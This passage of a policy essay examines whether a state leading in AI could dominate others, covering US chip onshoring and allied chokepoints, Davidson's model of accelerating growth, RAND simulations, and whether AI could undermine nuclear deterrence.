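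Even the correct figure is for planned spending with no end date. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* reports that TSMC gave no timetable for the latest $100 billion and said the pace would depend on demand. Construction under the earlier $165 billion plan was already due to continue beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

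The latest pledge followed a January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan. The United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and promised Taiwan the best available terms under any future chip tariffs. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest up to $250 billion in the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a further $250 billion as "additional Taiwan investment". Tung describes it as government guarantees that would let banks lend companies up to that amount, so it will become investment only if companies borrow.

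The US government has threatened chip companies as well as paid them. In September Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States would impose tariffs on chip companies that did not manufacture there, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). At a trade show in Taipei, a senior executive of ASE, the world's largest chip-packaging company, endorsed building abroad and added, "I don't think we have a choice".

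The US government has also invested in American companies. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded to the company under the CHIPS Act but not yet paid. Intel is the only American company trying to make the most advanced processors, and it makes its 2-nanometre-class chips in Arizona. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced $874 million for seven smaller companies working on memory, packaging, materials and other bottlenecks. The sum is modest by the industry's standards, but the choice of companies suggests that the government is now targeting production steps that new factories alone would not bring to the United States.

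Some American start-ups want to challenge ASML. Substrate, in San Francisco, is developing lithography that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator and hopes eventually to run its own chip factories. xLight is working on a more powerful source of EUV light, which the government agreed in December 2025 to support with up to $150 million. xLight intends the source to work with ASML's machines, so its success would give Americans a bigger part in making those machines but would not replace the machines.

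Chip production in Arizona has begun but is limited. TSMC's first factory there has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia*. The factory produced its first Blackwell wafers in October 2025. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a target of the third quarter of 2027 for 3-nanometre chips, and Tung expects 2-nanometre production there only around 2030. By then Taiwan should be one or two generations ahead.

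Packaging is further behind. According to Fan, the former official David Feith said in June 2026 that Blackwell wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC had only just started building its first American packaging plant that April. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but the American share of packaging for TSMC's AI chips was still roughly zero.

Closelooknet estimates that the United States now makes about 10% of the world's leading-edge processors, up from nothing. The estimate is rough, but it fits the official forecasts. A Taiwanese government research institute, quoted by Tung, expects the United States to have 16% of the world's capacity at 6 nanometres and below in 2029, compared with 61% for Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump expects a far higher US share, 50% of chip manufacturing, by the end of his term that year. The Semiconductor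 Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* cites a projection that the US share of advanced processor capacity will reach 28% by 2032.

These forecasts are older than TSMC's July pledge. But factories that take more than four years to build will not change the figures for 2029 much. According to SemiMedia, the market researcher IDC expects contract chipmaking capacity to grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and by 2.8% in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029. If those rates continued after 2029, the United States would need about 25 years to catch up with Taiwan. (IDC's rates include older kinds of chips, so this is only a rough guide.)

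The United States may not have to catch up, though. In 2025, AI chips used only about 12% of advanced processor production. At that share, a country with 10 or 16% of world capacity could supply much of the AI industry by ordering its factories to stop making phone and laptop chips. AI companies' needs have grown since then, and by mid-2026 leading-edge factories were short of capacity. Still, in an emergency the United States would probably run out of memory and packaging before it ran out of processors.

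### What Pax Silica offers

The United States is also trying to organise the suppliers it still needs. In December 2025 it launched the Pax Silica declaration, which covers everything from minerals to data centres. Voice of America reports that the State Department lists 25 signatories, including the European Union, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan, the most important supplier, is a "Non-Signatory Participant", probably because most of the signatories do not recognise it as a state. It supports the declaration through a separate joint statement with the United States.

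The declaration's signatories promise to work together on secure supplies, to rely less on suppliers that might coerce them, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries they distrust. They hope for investment, customers and an early say in American plans. But the declaration is not a binding treaty and does not entitle anyone to chips or AI models. Britain and Japan had signed it before the American government cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

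This looks something like the bargain Ikenberry describes, in which a leader gains cooperation by making its conduct more predictable. But the United States offers little in return for help keeping China out of the supply chain. Its partners get mostly the prospect of future business. They may have accepted this because they fear China more, or because they expect to do worse outside the group.

### Chokepoints in use

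The United States has already relied on allies' control of chokepoints to restrict China. It persuaded the Dutch government to withhold EUV machines from China starting in 2019, and in 2022 it restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan followed with controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines that September. Both countries risked losing valuable business with China, which imported chipmaking equipment worth $11.4 billion from Japan and $7.5 billion from the Netherlands in 2023, according to Tung.

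Washington needed active help, since Dutch and Japanese officials had to write the rules and refuse the licences. It could press for that help because its export rules can cover foreign equipment with American parts, and an EUV machine contains a light source from San Diego. When the United States extended these rules in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Taiwan is also exposed to American pressure, because TSMC's factories use American machines and its customers use American design software.

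This gives the United States strong leverage to make an ally stop selling to China, but less to make an ally sell to America. If Washington cut off parts for ASML, TSMC would eventually run short of machines and Nvidia of chips. Each side can stop production, so each has a reason to avoid a fight.

Taiwan has been careful with its leverage. In September 2025 it restricted exports of 47 chip products to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital, but it suspended the measure two days later. It has never tried anything similar with the United States, where it encourages investment while keeping the newest technology at home. After TSMC's July announcement, the Taiwanese government repeated that the largest capacity and most advanced processes would stay in Taiwan, according to フォーカス台湾's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026). The economics ministry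 had estimated in January that about 80% of TSMC's advanced capacity would still be in Taiwan in 2036.

Commentators disagree about whether this preserves the "silicon shield". Onshoring gives the United States less reason to protect Taiwan's factories, but the Arizona plants will depend on research and engineers in Taiwan for at least the next decade. Goldstein, who does not want the United States to fight over Taiwan, fears that the investment will work almost like a bribe and draw the country into a war. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said at the forum where Feith spoke that nobody who had recently visited Taiwan's chipmaking cities could think America was hollowing out the industry.

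In 2025 China got much more from its chokepoint, rare earths, than Taiwan has got from its own. China mines about 60% of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics, and processes 85% of it. In April 2025 it answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Within weeks some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt production lines. The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the restriction in July after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

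In October China announced wider controls, which would also have covered some foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

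China could carry out its threat because it does not rely on American protection and its economy was large enough to absorb the retaliation. Taiwan has neither advantage, although its chips are much harder to replace. A leader with a decisive military advantage might make China depend on it for protection too, but the leader would still need China's metals. The Pentagon has bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, to help pay for a large magnet factory that should open in 2028. Feith worries that China could also use older, simpler chips as leverage, and he wants the United States to bring production of those home as well.

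### Whether AI would shorten the wait

The replacement times so far come from projects in which humans did nearly all the work. AI could speed up some of that work. Nvidia already sells software that greatly accelerates the calculation of mask patterns, and AI systems could search for new materials, diagnose faults and design machine parts.

The time AI would save depends on how much of the work is research and design. Suppose that copying an EUV machine would take twelve years: eight for research and design, and four for building, testing and setting up suppliers. AI that did the research and design ten times faster would cut the total to 4.8 years. Even if that work were instant, the other four years would remain. To go much lower, the leader would also need robots that could build and test faster. If they halved the time for the physical work, the total would be 2.8 years.

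Experiments also take time. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a factory and engineers need ten rounds of full production to get the process right, the work will take two and a half years however quickly they analyse the results. They can shorten this by testing a few steps at a time or by running many variations at once. Good simulations could reduce the number of rounds, but the AI would need data that TSMC, ASML and their customers hold to build them. The leader could try to buy the data, steal it or collect its own in plants like the ones in Arizona.

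None of this has been tried with AI much more capable than today's. Current efforts still face problems with permits, water and a shortage of trained workers, which a clever design does little to solve. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the contest with China reaches a decisive stage. If that is right, the leader would still need foreign chips when its allies' help mattered most.

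But the chips already in the leader's data centres would keep working after its suppliers refused to sell it more, so it would not need a replacement for them immediately. If 10% of the chips failed or wore out each year, about 60% would be left after 4.8 years, and the leader could use them to run the AI that was building the replacement. It could also make do with worse chips, as China has. A refusal would therefore stop the leader's growth in compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) long before it stopped its existing AI. That would seriously harm the leader if a rival was close behind and still buying new chips, but a leader that was already far ahead could probably wait for the replacement.

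### The need for allies further up the chain

New factories in Arizona make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but they still need imported ASML machines and Japanese materials. Under the January trade deal, Taiwanese companies don't pay the relevant tariffs on equipment and materials they import for their American plants. Cytera argues that the United States will never be entirely self-sufficient in chips and should concentrate on a few bottlenecks while working with allies on the rest. One such collaboration is US-JOINT, in which twelve American and Japanese companies are developing new chip packaging methods.

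Onshoring may also depend on foreign customers. Opportimes (2026) reports that just over 70% of the American chip industry's revenue came from abroad in 2025, and warns that new American factories may not be profitable without access to those markets. A government that cared enough about independence could cover the losses, as governments do with weapons.

The leader would still be safer depending on the Netherlands and Japan than on Taiwan, because China is much less likely to invade them and an embargo on machines works more slowly than an embargo on chips. A factory that already has its EUV machines can keep using them for years if it gets spare parts and maintenance. ASML could withhold those, and according to a 2024 Bloomberg report it can disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. A leader preparing to do without allies would first want to stockpile parts, train its own technicians and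 remove any means of disabling the machines remotely.

Photoresist is harder to stockpile because it degrades within months. Japan could therefore stop an American factory sooner than the Netherlands could, even though Japanese chemicals are probably easier to copy than an EUV machine. As long as AI remains only a helpful tool, the leader will probably end these dependencies one at a time, starting with packaging and the simpler chemicals. AI that could work out how to build an EUV machine could probably also work out how to make photoresist, and the Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers might then all lose their leverage within a few years of one another.

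## Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

Even a state that made all its own chips would share the world with other large economies. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could pay for many soldiers, satellites and data centres. But some people expect AI to make the leading state's economy grow so fast that everyone else's would be tiny by comparison. Other states would then have little to offer or withhold, and the leader could reach that position without attacking anyone.

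Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from about 0.1% to 30% a year, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). At the low end, no country would outgrow the rest of the world. But governments are also considering larger effects. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when a few countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

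### Growth that speeds up with size

Today a country can use its output to buy more machines but not more people. If it doubles its factories without doubling its workforce, each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI and robots would remove this limit, because output could buy more labour, which would in turn produce more output. A larger economy could also pay for more research, and better technology would let each machine produce more, so the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

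He illustrates the idea with this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output and t is the number of years. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005 per year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its growth rate | Smaller bloc's output | Its growth rate | Larger bloc's share |
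|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

With ordinary exponential growth, both blocs would grow at the same steady rate, and the larger one's share would stay at 60%. Accelerating growth cannot continue for long, because under the formula the larger bloc's output becomes infinite four months after year 33. Davidson's argument only requires output to be doubling every couple of years or less before growth stops accelerating.

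The smaller bloc reaches an output of 600 about 17 years after the larger bloc did. This delay is the same as at the start, but the larger bloc now grows far more in those 17 years.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Real countries trade with one another, and Davidson accepts that this changes the result. If the United States starts with 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely among themselves, they act as one economy three times the size of the US economy and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or a trading bloc that has more than half.

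The United States and its allies might just qualify. Davidson's rough shares of world output are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, for a total of 50.5%. But such a thin majority would take a long time to produce a large lead. In the earlier example, the larger bloc reaches 90% of world output once its economy has grown 16-fold. A bloc that started with 50.5% would have to grow about 400-fold to reach the same share, and it might run into physical limits first.

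Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output and perhaps reach about 70%. He starts from Britain's share, which rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. Multiplying America's share by eight would give an impossible 200%, so a footnote in the Forethought essay instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 73%. This applies the growth in Britain's share to an American ratio, but correcting the error makes little difference. Britain's ratio to the rest of the world rose about 8.6-fold, which would give the United States 74%.

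The comparison with Britain is the bigger problem, because Britain started from almost nothing, grew for four centuries and still produced far less than half of world output in 1900. To make the same relative gain in 20 years, the American economy would have to outpace the rest of the world's by about 11% a year.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a leader with more than half of world output stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its majority and could still outgrow the others. It might accept the loss, reduce it by withdrawing from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. Davidson considers the loss small because a fast-growing economy would soon recover.

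On Davidson's formula, though, the length of the recovery depends on when the leader stops trading, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. A leader growing at 30% a year would need almost seven years to regain its lost output, while one growing at 300% would need about eight months. The leader would do better to keep trading until its growth was extremely fast, and its suppliers would keep some leverage until then. Davidson also assumes that everyone loses equally, but a leader that still needed foreign chips might lose more than its rivals.

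### Copying, and the factories abroad

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy AI models, and they can copy physical products by buying them and taking them apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. AI can also spread quickly. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

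The leading country could try to keep its technology at home, but its companies would want to sell it. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both can profit, and other German companies can learn from the robot. The American seller has little reason to care that this reduces America's future share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer today. Davidson thinks that would take a very large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks such an effort is most likely if an American-led bloc set out to exclude authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the leading country.

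American policy in 2026 has both promoted and restricted other countries' access to American technology. The White House paper describes technology exports as a way to establish global dominance, but exports also help other countries learn. Chip controls and the June ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models were meant to limit that access.

Companies would also want to sell because the foreign factories and workers that Davidson's plan for middle powers relies on are complements to AI, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Even if a single AI company charged monopoly prices and took most of the profit, the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and they could build the next generation of robots.

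A leader that had its robots built abroad would therefore give potential rivals the means to grow without it. But it would need those foreign factories only until its own robots could build more robots quickly.

Technology has sometimes spread quickly between countries and sometimes slowly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites research that found large gaps opening between countries as modern growth began, and other research that found poorer countries catching up in recent decades. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. China and Germany have the engineers and factories to copy a leader, so the spread of technology might keep them close to it while doing little for poorer countries.

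### Whether allies would be next

A bloc that outgrew its rivals would also set a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join.

Davidson does not find this objection very convincing. He suggests that a shared ideology might keep the winners united, that AI might help them make binding promises to one another, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. These answers work better for a single country than for an alliance. On his figures, the United States would produce almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output, so even a small further gain would let it outgrow its allies. The allies would need a reason to believe that it would not, and the earlier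 two-period example showed how hard it is to make such a promise credible.

### Resources in space

An economic lead might still end once the leader had discovered most possible technology, because its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources beyond Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy available in the solar system, other countries could no longer catch up just by copying its technology.

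Space could also make a smaller lead much larger. A country with 60% of world output might take nearly all the resources in space if the first to arrive could keep others out. Davidson leaves open whether this is possible. Other states would have good reason to resist early, while the leader still depended on launch sites and factories on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, although a state that nobody could punish might ignore it. If the leader secured these resources, it would have much less reason to worry about how others would treat it if it later declined.

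### Whether a few months would be enough

Davidson expects followers to have some time to copy the leader. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this time might be too short. He estimated that since industrialisation began, a 30-year technological lead would sometimes have been enough to conquer the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but he thought a single AI project would be easier to guard than a whole economy.

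Kokotajlo later found what he called a "big mistake" in this argument. A rival that lacks 30 of the leader's ideas needs three years to catch up if it discovers ten ideas a year, but less than four months if AI helps it discover 100 a year. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents ideas available to everyone, the second car gets closer in time. A leader would therefore have to produce a large part of the world's progress itself and keep it secret.

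In comments to Davidson, one reader still argued that a lead of months could be enough. If AI advanced American technology at 100 times the normal speed, the reader said, German engineers would need months to understand a new machine, by which time it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, and that AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying. The reader answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too weak to keep up.

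Davidson partly agreed. He estimated that during a burst of very rapid AI progress, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. But he expected the burst to end, after which others would get AI that was about as good. They could still catch up if factories and robots had years of expansion ahead.

Much therefore depends on how quickly factories and robots can build copies of themselves. The table is based on three assumptions that favour the United States: that it starts with 25% of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure), that all of this capital can multiply, and that capital elsewhere does not grow during the American head start.

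| Time for the leader's capital to double | US share after a 6-month head start | US share after a 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 57% |
| 6 months | 40% | 84% |
| 3 months | 57% | 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | Nearly 100% |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, although he thinks it might double faster after a burst of AI progress. With a one-year doubling time, a six-month head start would leave the United States well short of half the world economy. To reach half, its capital would have to double about every four months. AI might achieve this with entirely new kinds of machines, but nobody has shown that such machines are possible.

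A slower pace would also help essential suppliers. As Davidson pointed out, ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for the runner-up to catch up. It would lose that option if the leader could stop the runner-up from building equally good AI.

### What the simulations found

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates a less dramatic outcome than explosive growth. It models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In the assistive scenario, AI only helps people. In the autonomous scenario, it can replace workers and researchers, and buying more computing hardware creates more AI workers. Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions, growth averaged 5.8% a year with autonomous AI and 2.0% with assistive AI. The difference averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

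Sytsma did not model two rival countries, trade or copying. But if the United States grew at 5.8% a year and everyone else at 2.0%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41% in 20 years and reach half in 30. That would be a large shift in power, but until then the rest of the world could still form a bigger trading bloc.

In some of Sytsma's runs, the growth advantage was more than ten percentage points a year. It became very large when AI made up at least 90% of researchers, and was much smaller when AI and humans shared the work. The result depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware could support. Sytsma left out limits on electricity and assumed that AI would be safe and could replace people without major disruption, so growth might be slower in practice.

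A later RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), did model two rival blocs. It tracked the leader's advantage in AI quality, AI use across its economy, and hardware. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. Its lead faded in about 20% of runs. In 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

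These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or reinforces itself. Sytsma drew this number evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead should have reinforced itself in more than 60% of runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. By a rough calculation, a gap that large appeared in nearly 80% of them and in only about 5% of the others. The simulation therefore mostly shows how much the outcome depends on whether AI can keep improving itself faster than others can copy it.

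Sytsma's results also suggest that followers would have to act early. Sytsma tested a policy that restricted the leader's technology and hardware after its income reached five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% with it.

### What comparative advantage can and cannot do

Trade can benefit both countries even when one is far more productive at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each country gains by concentrating on what it gives up least to produce.

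Suppose an hour of the leader's machine time can make 100 doses of medicine or 100 chairs, while an hour of work in a smaller country can make one dose or four chairs. The smaller country gives up a quarter of a dose to make a chair, while the leader gives up a whole dose. If they trade two chairs for a dose, the smaller country gets two doses for an hour's work instead of one. The leader gets two chairs for each dose, instead of the one chair it could have made in the same machine time.

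The gains from trade can matter much more to one side than to the other. If each side has 1,000 hours and the smaller country trades all its chairs, it gets 2,000 doses instead of the 1,000 it could have made. The leader saves 20 hours of machine time, or 2% of its total. If its economy then grows 100-fold while the smaller one stays the same, the saving falls to 0.02%. Shipping and inspection might cost more than that. The smaller country could still want to trade, but threatening to stop would get it almost nothing.

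Comparative advantage also assumes that each side can keep what it owns. In the example, the leader trades 2,000 doses for the chairs. If occupying the weaker country and using its land and metals took fewer resources than making those doses, the leader might prefer to seize the land and metals. The reader who argued with Davidson made a similar point about European colonies, where foreign companies built mines and railways but local people did not get most of the gains. Trade would be safer for the weaker country if it could still resist, or if the leader had other reasons not to use force.

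Very unequal growth would also make it cheap for the larger bloc to be generous. In year 33 of Davidson's example, it could double the smaller bloc's income by giving away about 2% of its own output. That would lower the financial cost of a bargain, but the larger bloc would still give up just as much by accepting limits on its power.

### Signs to look for in growth and trade

If Davidson's model is right, the leading country's growth rate should keep rising, perhaps from 3% to 6% and then 12%, and so should its share of world output. A single jump to about 6% would be closer to Sytsma's average result. If other countries sped up a year or two later, that would probably be a sign of diffusion.

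Two other measurements would be useful earlier. One is how long foreign companies take to match a new American product, and whether that delay shrinks as progress speeds up. The other is how long an automated factory takes to produce the equipment for another one. If that time fell from years to months, it would support the view that a short lead could be enough. It would also matter where companies built these factories and whether the profits went to AI developers or to foreign manufacturers.

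Data on today's AI might not predict a later change in economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people's impressions of how much AI helps them may not match its economic effect. It also reports the argument that current productivity figures reveal little about AI that could overcome the obstacles to its own use. Slow growth now is therefore weaker evidence against explosive growth later than rapid acceleration would be in favor of it.

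Trade figures can also mislead, because a leader that imports little may still depend on other states. If its imports fell from 14% of its output to 1%, the remaining 1% could include the machines that print its chips or the rare earths in its robots' motors, which China has already shown it can withhold. A better test is how much output the leader loses when a foreign supplier stops selling, and how long it takes to recover.

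## Whether AI could remove other states' military power to refuse

A state with an economy many times larger than everyone else's might still be unable to give orders to a country with nuclear weapons. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries have had little success making its government do things it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave this example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They think AI could let one state dominate the others if AI broke nuclear deterrence, but probably not otherwise.

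### What nuclear weapons let a state refuse

A country can deter a nuclear attack if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked with them. The size of its arsenal matters less than whether enough of it would survive. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

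Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear states depend more on nerve than on strength. A nuclear threat is most believable when a country's territory or the survival of its government is at stake, and much less believable over smaller matters. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib similarly note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian strike. Goldstein and Salib expect that a nuclear state that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose most of its military influence elsewhere.

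Even an attack on nuclear forces may not bring nuclear retaliation. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, although it had long insisted that it might do so after such an attack, according to Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply much of the chip industry, have none. Britain has its own warheads but draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. If AI left nuclear deterrence intact, China and Russia could still refuse an American demand that threatened their survival, but most middle powers would need some other way to refuse.

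### Three ways to disarm a nuclear state

An attacker could destroy a rival's weapons before launch, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with all of these, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it would make any of them reliable.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface, and underwater drones could follow any submarines it found. But the drones have limited endurance, and a rival could sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous.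 Still, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, so an attacker might gain a temporary advantage.

Finding missile trucks suits AI better. American satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can read, and parade photographs of the trucks could help train a system to recognise them. An attacker would probably bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so even a rough location would save many warheads. The defender could respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving its trucks faster.

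Winter-Levy finds a cyberattack on command systems the hardest possibility to judge. The attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear strike if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

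A missile defence system would have less than 30 minutes to track and hit possibly hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help the system tell warheads from decoys, but rivals would hide or falsify the data needed to train the AI. Rivals could also avoid the system by delivering bombs by underwater drone.

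Much of this reasoning depends on the weaker side having time to respond. It would probably notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice better software for reading the satellite pictures its rival already collected. Winter-Levy therefore thinks rapid AI progress could create dangerous periods in which deterrence is weaker than one side realises.

### What a 99% success rate would achieve

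Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

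In the earlier example of the leader's costs, a 1% chance of a nuclear strike was enough to make the bargain better than domination. A leader in that position would need slightly better odds than those in the bottom row. A larger arsenal would be even harder to destroy completely. Against 600 warheads, roughly what China has, a 99% chance of destroying each one would leave only a 0.2% chance of destroying them all.

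But the warheads would not survive or fail independently. If the attacker had a 90% chance of disabling the command system, and doing so stopped every launch, its overall chance of success would be about 91%, even with only a 99% chance of destroying each warhead. With a 99% chance of disabling the system, its overall chance would exceed the 99% in the bottom row. Sealed letters and automatic launch systems therefore matter a great deal, because they let some weapons fire without orders from the capital.

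Correlated errors can also help the defender. If there is a 5% chance that one type of decoy fools all the attacker's sensors, the attacker's chance of complete success is at most 95%, however accurate its missiles are.

Missile defence would make a nearly successful strike more useful. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If their failures were independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 96% of the time. If a strike had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads before launch, this defence would raise the chance that none got through from 13% to about 92%. However, at four per warhead, the interceptors could engage only 11 warheads, and decoys could use up the interceptors.

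Experts disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American governments have long followed a policy of damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thought this way might take risks that others would consider insane, and rival states would have to take that possibility seriously.

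### How a large AI lead could change the odds

Govind Pimpale, the blogger who proposed the practical test of decisive strategic advantage, is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), he argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the attacker has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender.

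He imagines the leader building large groups of satellites that would search for submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones that would follow them, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral objection to a strike. An attack would be easiest in peacetime, when most missile trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before the rival's leaders could decide how to respond.

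Pimpale's evidence on costs is weaker than his description of the weapons. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, manufacturing, materials and parts would also have to become 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale expects parts to become much cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing. Even after a tenfold reduction, a $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile it is meant to stop. But a leader whose economy was 20 times larger than its rival's could afford to outspend it ten to one.

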